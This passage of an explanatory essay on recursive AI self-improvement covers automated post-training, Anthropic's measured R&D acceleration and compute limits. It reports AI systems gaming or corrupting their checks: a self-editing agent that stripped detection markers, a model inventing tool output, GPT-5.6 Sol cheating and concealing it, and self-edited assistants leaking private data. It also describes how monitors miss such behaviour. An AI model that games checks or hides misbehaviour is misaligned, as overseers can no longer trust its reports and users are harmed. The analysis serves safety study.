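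Suppose the delivery program used a small neural network instead of a table of speeds. The weekday speeds wouldn't be written in the code, so the program couldn't add a Saturday table beside them. It could add Saturday records to the training data and retrain the network. It would then have to recheck its weekday predictions too, because retraining may have changed every weight.

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in a training run at

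operations ≈ 6 × weights × pieces of training text

Doubling both the model and its training data therefore quadruples the work. (In some models only part of the weights handle each piece of text, and only those count.)

### A-Evolve-Training: eight workers and four rounds

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that ran four rounds of post-training without people. It trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for a public Kaggle competition held by the chip company NVIDIA. The competition's puzzles ask a model to work out a hidden rule from examples and apply it, in areas such as bit manipulation and algebraic equations. All entrants started from the same model.

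People first prepared and checked a workspace with the model, the training code, the code that builds the training data and the evaluation code. In each round, the system makes eight copies of the workspace and gives each to a coding agent, called a worker. One worker trains the unchanged version, which shows how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as changes to the mix of training data or the training schedule. A worker edits the code, launches the training run, repairs failures, tests the model at several points during training and writes up the results.

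Another agent then summarises the eight results and fetches the competition's public leaderboard. A "meta agent" reads the summary and writes the instructions for the next round, including the settings to keep and a growing list of approaches that failed. It works under a set of rules, the "constitution", that it can read but not change.

The workers keep no memory of earlier rounds, and every round starts from a fresh copy of the original workspace, even after a success. Only the written instructions carry over. An earlier design, which used separate agents for data, training and evaluation, failed. Shi and colleagues think that unnoticed changes piled up as the agents built on one another's unfinished work, making the results impossible to compare. This is plausible, though they give no scores for the older design.

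| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Workspace prepared by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Tune basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combine gains, measure noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raise the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Look for gains that carry over | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system's entry ranked 8th of roughly 4,000. The system has also trained Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights from start to finish. Shi and colleagues make no claim about the quality of those models because they had no human results to compare them with.

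### When the internal score stopped helping

For the first two rounds, the internal score was a good guide because it rose with the leaderboard score. In the third round, the workers concentrated on equations, where the model looked weakest. They raised its score on equations from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82 and the overall internal score to between 0.93 and 0.94, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

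The system also tried the reverse, giving equations less weight in training. The internal score on equations fell, but the leaderboard score did not. Together, the two results suggest that equations were not what limited the model's leaderboard score.

The meta agent then told the workers to look instead for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the outside one. The workers rebalanced the types of puzzle in the training data and used a reweighted score to decide which point in a training run to keep. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

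Shi and colleagues claim too much when they describe this as discovery on the grounds that the system "changed what counted as evidence". The constitution already ranked the leaderboard above the internal score, treated a gap between the two as a warning, and required the meta agent to switch to other kinds of change if the leaderboard stalled for two rounds. People had supplied the rule for distrusting the internal score, and the system applied it sensibly. Applying it was still useful, because round 3 would have ranked as the greatest success on the internal score alone.

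The change of strategy may also have gained less than the table shows. Even on 1,000 puzzles, a score of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.011, so the last rise of 0.01 could easily be chance. The rise from 0.80 to 0.86 over the whole campaign is harder to explain by chance.

The system read the leaderboard in every round and used it to decide what to try next, so the puzzles behind the 0.86 score, which the paper calls held-out, influenced the choice of the final recipe. Human entrants could use the leaderboard too, which makes the comparison with 0.87 fairer, but both scores may be too high. Kaggle normally decides a competition on a separate, private part of the test data. Shi and colleagues report the public standing on 1 June 2026, which doesn't show how the entry did on puzzles that hadn't influenced its development.

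The experiment covers one campaign, one model and one benchmark. It also lacks a step that self-improvement needs, because the trained Nemotron model did not replace the coding agents that trained it, so those agents were no better at the end than at the start, apart from their notes.

### How the cost of a trial grows

Most earlier experiments with automated AI research used models with about 124 million weights, similar in size to the 2019 language model GPT-2. Shi and colleagues estimate how many times harder each part of the work becomes at 30 billion weights, but they describe these ratios as rough illustrations, not measurements.

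| Part of the work | Small model | 30-billion-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | A few settings | Data, training method, schedules, evaluation | 10 |
| Running one trial | Minutes | Long runs on many processors | 1,000 |
| Planning a series of trials | Try nearly everything | Spend the budget on a few ideas | 100 |
| Supporting machinery | One script, one processor | Clusters, storage, recovery from failures | 100 |

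The paper is imprecise about how long a trial takes. It says in one place that a training run takes weeks, and in another that feedback from a trial arrives after hours or days. Either way, longer trials mean an agent can run fewer experiments in the same time. An agent that runs five-minute experiments one after another can finish 288 in a day. With three-day experiments, the same number would take more than two years.

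Noise makes this worse, because two runs of the same recipe give slightly different models. Suppose that such scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, and that a new recipe is truly better by 0.01. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 per cent level, the system needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01/0.01)² ≈ 16

runs of each recipe, or 32 in all. With five-minute runs, that takes under three hours. With three-day runs it takes 96 days one at a time, or 12 days with all eight workers on the same question, and the answer settles only a single edit.

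Improving a model is still hard when experiments take little compute. Shi and colleagues cite a benchmark on which leading agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to a GPT-2-sized model, even with detailed hints.

### AlphaEvolve and the software that trains its own model

An agent can avoid most of these costs by making training faster rather than trying to improve its result. It can test a speedup without a new training run by timing the new code and checking that it produces the same numbers as the old code.

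Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs each new version through an automatic evaluator and builds on the better ones. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied the system to a matrix-multiplication routine that Google uses to train Gemini. The routine splits a large multiplication into blocks that suit the chip, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the blocks. It used half of the matrix sizes collected from real use to guide the search and kept the other half for testing. With the new rule, the routine ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent.

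Making the routine 23 per cent faster cut total training time by only 1 per cent because, under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the time. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes 1/1.23 of its old time, a saving of about 19 per cent. If that saved 1 per cent of the whole, the routine had taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

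In the same work, AlphaEvolve sped up another routine, which handles the "attention" step in language models, by about 32 per cent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. These savings are valuable for a company of Google's size, and the tests behind them are hard to dispute.

They are also the clearest case of a model improving the process that produces its successors. The feedback is weak, though, because 1 per cent of a three-month training run is less than a day. The saving doesn't make the next model more capable unless Google uses the saved time for more training, and the feedback continues only if that model finds savings that the last one missed.

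### The loop inside an AI company

AI companies run a much larger version of this loop that includes people. Researchers decide what to investigate, models write much of the code and help run the experiments, and the resulting model helps with the next round. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews every change, loops in which people only audit the results of automatic tests, and closed loops with no human review. They point out that outsiders can observe the companies' practice only through what the companies choose to publish.

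METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear test of success, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before,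 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, in which case part of the speed-up was catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

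In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to produce a one-off jump in scores. In an invented example, if the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the last year, but 5 of those points came from a one-off jump, the other 14 would be 1.4 times the old yearly rise. Ord's reading of the real scores also gives about 1.4. With only one year of data and few models, it is hard to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

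### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the benchmark scores, which were the part Anthropic had left unredacted. METR opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by stating that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

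Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but readers outside the company have to trust METR in part to accept the estimate of 2, and the published scores fit 1.4 nearly as well.

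The public part also relies on models that outsiders can't test. METR included three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained since the summer. thezvi notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR says it may have overestimated the speed-up by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on checkable tasks, or to Anthropic's unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025. It says it may instead have underestimated the speed-up if some growth rates have recently risen again, as some signs suggest, or if the index understates real-world effects.

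### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can speed up without building a self-improving program, for example by hiring more people, buying more chips or having a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain. Taken literally, the estimate means that AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8 and other causes account for the rest of the increase. METR thinks the other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

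Employees who used the strongest internal model gave a much higher estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, they said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a weaker model.

People are poor judges of such things, but 12 and 2 can both be right. Suppose that research is a chain of steps, and that AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. By Amdahl's law, the whole goes

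1/(1 − s + s/12)

times as fast, which equals 2 when s is about 55 per cent. Under the same assumption, the earlier sixfold gain would have given a pace of 1.83. Doubling the reported productivity would thus have added only 9 per cent to the pace, and no further gain on the same steps could raise it above 2.2. To go faster than that, AI would have to take over steps that people still do.

In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the evaluation was not fully independent. Rodriguez describes the August share as about a quarter of the research, done end to end. If that quarter had taken no time and the rest had gone at the old pace, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would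 therefore require substantial help with the other three-quarters. This agrees with METR's interviews, in which staff credited most of the speed-up to AI assistance and little of it to work that AI did alone.

Code output is easier to measure than research output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for AI progress overall.

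None of these figures shows that the feedback sustains itself. If AI assistance doubled the pace once and its usefulness then stayed the same, progress would be twice as fast but would not keep accelerating. For the gains to compound, as in the ratio model, each new model would have to raise the pace again. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year to full recursive self-improvement, but one year of faster score gains is little data to extrapolate from.

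### A threshold and a voluntary delay

Anthropic had set a safety threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

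On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statement to investors is therefore largely a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

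A company can also slow the loop deliberately. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date or the delay. If Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait, each pass through the loop will take two weeks longer.

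### Whether more research labour can replace compute

Copies of a model can supply far more research labour than a company could hire, but they can't supply the chips their experiments need. How much the supply of chips limits research depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes, so that plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, or complements, so that the scarcer one limits progress.

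Economists describe both cases with one formula. Let K be research compute and L research labour, whether human or AI. With equal importance for each, research output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and σ = 1/(1 − ρ) measures how easily one replaces the other. Start with K and L both at 1, keep compute fixed and multiply labour by 100. If σ is 2, output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises 1.98-fold, and no amount of extra labour can double it.

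Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies choose the most cost-effective mix of researchers and compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy more compute per researcher, and the increase will be larger if researchers and compute can more easily replace each other.

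The first estimate counts raw compute and gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. The second counts how many experiments near the scale of the leading models that compute could run, and gives σ = −0.10, which is effectively zero because the theory doesn't allow negative values. On that estimate, a hundred times as much labour would achieve almost nothing without more compute.

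The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while leading models became larger. Companies bought far more compute per researcher, which makes it look as if compute can easily replace researchers, but each full-scale experiment also needed far more compute. The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. A short timing test was enough for AlphaEvolve's multiplication routine. But for the recipes in A-Evolve-Training, even a thorough internal test on the full 30-billion-weight model stopped predicting the outside score, and a test on a smaller model would probably not have been more reliable.

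Neither estimate is firm. Four companies over about a decade are a small sample, and people did the research in those years. AI researchers might learn more from small experiments than people do, or might waste compute on poor experiments because they can come up with ideas so easily.

METR's investigation found no sign of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithmic ideas over the next 12 months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident in this finding. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. The effect of extra labour with a fixed stock of chips also remains untested, since Anthropic's compute did not stay fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that is compatible with compute growing throughout.

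### Hardware and tests in the real world

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, has cited hardware and real-world testing as obstacles to runaway self-improvement. The hardware argument is strongest over the long run. A program can rewrite itself in minutes, but a new chip usually takes years to design and manufacture, and a data centre needs land, power and cooling. In the short run, software can still get more out of existing chips, as AlphaEvolve did, though nobody knows how many such gains remain.

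Testing in the real world limits how fast the program can improve, and better software can't always remove that limit. Suppose that each round takes one day to produce a rewrite and nine days to collect the outside data needed to judge it. An improver that produces rewrites a hundred times as fast shortens the round from 10 days to 9.01, which allows only 11 per cent more rounds. It could run several tests side by side or find a quicker measurement, but neither helps much when the outcome takes years, as with the bank's loans. METR's estimate is of little use for work of this kind, because it covers tasks whose results a computer can check quickly.

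## When the program raises its score by corrupting the check

Outside data are worth waiting for only if the score computed from them reflects how well the program works. A rewrite can raise that score by doing the task better, as the Saturday table did for the delivery program. It can also raise the score without doing the task better, because the score is only a proxy for the goal. If the company averages the error only over deliveries that have a prediction, a rewrite that skips difficult trips will lower the average error, but customers on those trips will get no predicted arrival time.

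A rewrite can also change the evaluator. In the delivery program, a rewrite could wait for the scanner record and then store the recorded time as the prediction. The program would then show an error of zero every day without altering the scanner records. So both the outside data and the code that makes the comparison have to be protected from the program.

Ordinary repair systems already exploit gaps in their tests, producing patches that pass without fixing the bug. A program that edits itself can also change the evaluator if the check, or anything the check reads, lies within the code that the program may edit. Researchers call both kinds of failure reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, also counts neglect of unmeasured qualities as reward hacking. None of this requires an intention to cheat, because the acceptance rule keeps a rewrite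 that breaks the check by accident if the score goes up.

### Eurisko's self-promoting heuristic

An early case comes from Eurisko, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Its predecessor, AM, explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing promising topics and experiments. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The obvious next step was to have the program explore heuristics too.

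Eurisko stored each concept as a list of named slots, and it stored its heuristics the same way, so one heuristic could modify another, for example by altering a random slot to make a narrower version of a rule. A slot called Worth held a number up to 1,000, and another slot named the concept's creator. The journalist George Johnson describes how these values changed as Eurisko designed fleets for Traveller, a game of space battles. In simulated battles, armour easily stopped energy guns, so the Worth of Energy Gun fell from 500 to 100. The creator slots all contained "Lenat" at first, but more and more of them came to name the heuristic that had produced the concept.

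One of Eurisko's heuristics falsely listed itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, according to an account by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. This would have led Eurisko to use it more often. The heuristic could do this because heuristics were able to write to the slot that recorded which heuristic deserved credit.

Eurisko's results outside its own records were real. Its fleet won a Traveller competition by beating other players' fleets, which a false name in a creator slot couldn't do. The organisers changed the rules a week before the next competition, and Eurisko won again with a new fleet. They then told Lenat that they would cancel the event if he entered a third time. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, report that Eurisko also produced some novel designs for three-dimensional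 electronic devices.

But the program did not take off. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg attribute this to the many concepts and starting heuristics that people had to enter for every new subject. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had not fulfilled its promise either, since "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues met a similar problem when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal. They had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that ran their agents, sometimes made false claims about its tools when its log grew very long. In one case it reported that six tests had passed and invented their output, but it had not run anything. They asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to edit the agent to stop this.

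Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 points on each. It earned up to 1 point if the log contained no false claims of tool use. Only then could it earn up to 1 more, if the model used tools every time the agent called it. To spot false claims, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking code from the agent while it edited itself and told it not to change the markers.

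In a run of 150 rounds, one agent averaged 1.67, which would fit full marks on two tasks and half marks on the third. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried several ways to deal with false claims, such as deleting a claim from the text when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites, but the model kept making false claims. The detector missed them because a rewrite had removed the markers it relied on.

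The rewrite replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool call, so it may have been a clumsy attempt to improve the logs, but the score would have risen either way. An acceptance rule based only on scores would rank this agent above the one that had partly solved the problem. Running the agent on more tasks wouldn't have helped, because the detector would have found nothing on those either.

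The agent had access to the log that the checking code examined, but not to the code itself. Zhang and colleagues found that agents still gamed the score less often when the code was hidden, although the paper gives no rates for either condition.

### How cheating distorts measured ability

AI evaluators face the same problem with systems that don't edit themselves. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

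| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though they come from the same attempts by the same model. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a long horizon.

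On the lowest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. METR also judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the figure of 270 hours is very unlikely to reflect its real ability. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

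Cheating rates vary widely between models. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models solved 86 and 89 per cent of the tasks, so a high score did not depend on cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reward-based training, whose rate was 0.6 per cent. This suggests that training for reward can encourage cheating, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change the rate.

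A self-improving program can raise its score by cheating as well as by getting better at its tasks. If METR's tasks had guided a search for better versions of an agent and nobody had looked for cheating, a rewrite that only made the agent cheat more could have looked like a huge advance.

### Protecting the check

The most direct remedy is an evaluator that the program can't write to. It should run on a separate machine and collect its own observations. In the delivery example, that machine would store a copy of each prediction before the van leaves. In the experiment with false tool claims, the software that runs the tools, rather than the agent's own code, could have recorded each use. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

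Protecting the evaluator from the program's edits takes little effort and should be the first step, but it also prevents the program from repairing the evaluator. If a sixth of the tests are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, they stay faulty until a person fixes them. Protection also doesn't narrow the gap between the proxy and the goal, so the delivery program could still skip the difficult trips.

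Fresh held-out data expose memorised answers and overfitting, but they don't help when the check itself is broken, because a program that copies the recorded times will have zero error on any deliveries. To detect a broken check, the company needs a measurement from a separate source, such as complaints from customers who were out when the driver rang. In A-Evolve-Training, the public leaderboard exposed a misleading internal score. Independent measurements cost money, though, and each becomes somewhat less useful once the program starts selecting rewrites by it.

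Human reviewers catch things that don't show up in any score. The agent's perfect score on false tool claims looked like success until the researchers examined what it had changed. But reviewing 150 rewrites at half an hour each would take one person about two working weeks.

Even a good reviewer may not protect the check over many rounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 rewrites raise the score, of which 50 are real improvements and 20 corrupt the check. A reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 and never rejects a good rewrite passes 54, of which 4, or 7 per cent, are corrupt. If the program adopts ten rewrites that each carry that risk, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − (50/54)¹⁰, or 54 per cent. Once the program adopts a corrupt rewrite, its later scores may be meaningless.

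A language model can do the reviewing more cheaply, though it has the usual weaknesses of a learned judge. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, used a model to help audit 1,300 attempts. The model gave each attempt a suspicion score, with 0 for honest work, about 0.3 for a first step toward cheating, and 0.85 or more for submitted work that deliberately bypassed the check.

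Any review also selects for cheating that reviewers miss. METR raised a related concern after it found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. A self-improving program could come to evade detection through selection alone, because the reviewer rejects rewrites that look like cheating and the program keeps building on the rest.

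### Evaluators that change along with the agents

A protected, unchanging test eventually stops distinguishing good agents from better ones. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student, says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), "The test does not merely measure progress, it defines it." In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) therefore improve the evaluator together with the agent. They named their system after the biological hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors evolve too.

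If a program can choose its own evaluator, the easiest way for it to raise its score is to choose a lenient one. To prevent this, the system divides the search into periods called epochs and doesn't change the evaluator during an epoch. Meanwhile, it develops rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

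To compare evaluators, the system uses a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy. After S right answers and F wrong ones, it takes a low percentile, such as the 5th, of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

which describes how plausible each possible accuracy is. An evaluator with 9 right out of 10 gets about 0.64, and one with 80 right out of 100 gets about 0.73. The longer record wins despite its lower raw score, so a few lucky verdicts seldom put a bad evaluator in charge. If every estimate is within η of the true accuracy on the fixed examples, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the evaluator it replaces.

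The agents still can't alter the known answers or the scoring software, and the known answers have to come from people or tests. The method lets the judge of a paper improve without human help, but only as far as we can use the human decisions to tell a good judge from a bad one.

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluators never changed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the agents still had to pass tests, and a co-evolving code reviewer also evaluated their work. The final agent solved 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for the agent with fixed evaluators. The published percentages are all consistent with 112 test results per agent. If that is the number, the lead is eight results, or about 1.3 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

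The larger gains were in writing research papers, a task with no test to pass. On average, four AI reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of the rival's papers and 38.8 per cent of the new system's, with a similar amount of search. Five times as much search raised the new system's rate only to 40.5 per cent. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but without that reviewer the averages are still about 26 and 42 per cent. No human reviewers assessed the papers, so the result establishes only that AI reviewers accepted the new system's papers more often.

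On Olympiad proofs, the new system's best proof writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7, while a pipeline designed by people averaged 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the writer, the writer averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. These differences are all within the noise, but they fit the pattern we would expect if a writer and its grader develop the same preferences.

The system can also correct a bias in its judges. The rival system's paper reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that one reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of both kinds. Its accuracy on the human decisions was 80 per cent, lower than the lenient reviewer's. It was also far too harsh on human papers,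 since half of those in the data had been good enough to accept. Rewarding rejection also meant assuming that the AI-written papers deserved it, so a reviewer would still gain by rejecting the writer's papers even if the writer had really improved.

Chen and colleagues see the greatest safety risks in systems that change their own evaluators without human review. By that standard, the Red Queen Gödel Machine is safer as long as people supply the known answers.

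### Harm that the score doesn't measure

An agent can also get worse in ways its score doesn't measure, even when nobody tampers with anything. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) called this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe in risky situations, because it mostly learns how to get things done.

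Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect in *SEABench*. Their agents were personal assistants with access to an invented user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent could edit one part of its scaffold: its standing instructions, its memory handling, or its tools. It first worked through ordinary tasks and edited that part after feedback on whether it had completed them, but it got no feedback on safety. The researchers then stopped the editing and gave it new tasks, each of which it could complete safely.

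The self-edited agents completed 47.2 per cent of these tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the same agents without edits. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, for instance by disclosing private details or acting without permission, while the unedited agents did so in none. One agent had written a tool that hid sensitive information only when asked.

The contrast between 316 and 0 greatly exaggerates the effect. Das and colleagues were looking for failures caused by self-editing, so they kept tests that the unedited agent passed and reworded them up to five times to find versions that the edited agent failed. It is fairer to compare the agents on every version of every task tried. The edited agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the unedited agents failed 833 (24 per cent). Self-editing fairly clearly raises the failure rate, but the size of the increase in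 ordinary use is uncertain and may be smaller than this, since the search steered toward tasks that trip up edited agents.

The remedies for a corrupted check would not have prevented these failures, because the check was working. It measured whether the agents finished their tasks, and they got better at that. Adding safety to the score would help with the harms someone has thought to test for.

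Das and colleagues also tried a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and blocks its output if a risk appears unresolved. With Kimi K2.5, one of their three models, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the harm from edited instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of the harm from edited tools. An agent's written reasoning can show no sign of risk even when the agent then calls a tool whose code leaks the data, so someone also has to inspect what the tool produces.

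## What logic, information and statistics rule out

Better engineering can protect an evaluator or replace a faulty test, but it can't get around a theorem. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* collects arguments that self-improvement has limits in principle, and several of them rest on proven results. But those results hold only under certain assumptions, so they cover fewer cases than the arguments built on them. A program that tests its rewrites against outside data often doesn't meet those assumptions.

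### Rice's theorem: no checker works for every rewrite

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. It shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. A self-improving program therefore cannot have a checker that reads any rewrite and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the rewrite behaves better than the current version.

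The proof uses the fact that a program can obtain its own text (Kleene's recursion theorem). Suppose the courier company had such a checker, and "better" meant a lower average error on the last 200 deliveries. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker outputs. If the output is "better", the program predicts 1,000 minutes for every trip. If it is "not better", the program returns the recorded times, so its error is zero. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

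Nobody would write such a perverse program for a courier company, and the theorem leaves ordinary cases open. A checker could give the correct result for every rewrite the company ever sees. It could also return "don't know" when a case is too hard, or accept only code in a restricted form. Yampolskiy writes that it is impossible to test an arbitrarily chosen program for such a property. This means that no single method works for all programs, but someone may still find a proof for a particular one. He adds that the theorem isn't an obstacle for programs that people have designed with a specific goal in mind.

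Rice's theorem doesn't rule out testing, because a test only checks what the rewrite does on particular inputs within a time limit, such as one second for each prediction. A computer can find out what any program does in 200 seconds by running it for that long. A rewrite that runs out of time fails, and this includes the perverse program. If the checker simply runs it, the program runs the checker, which runs the program again, and so on until the time is up.

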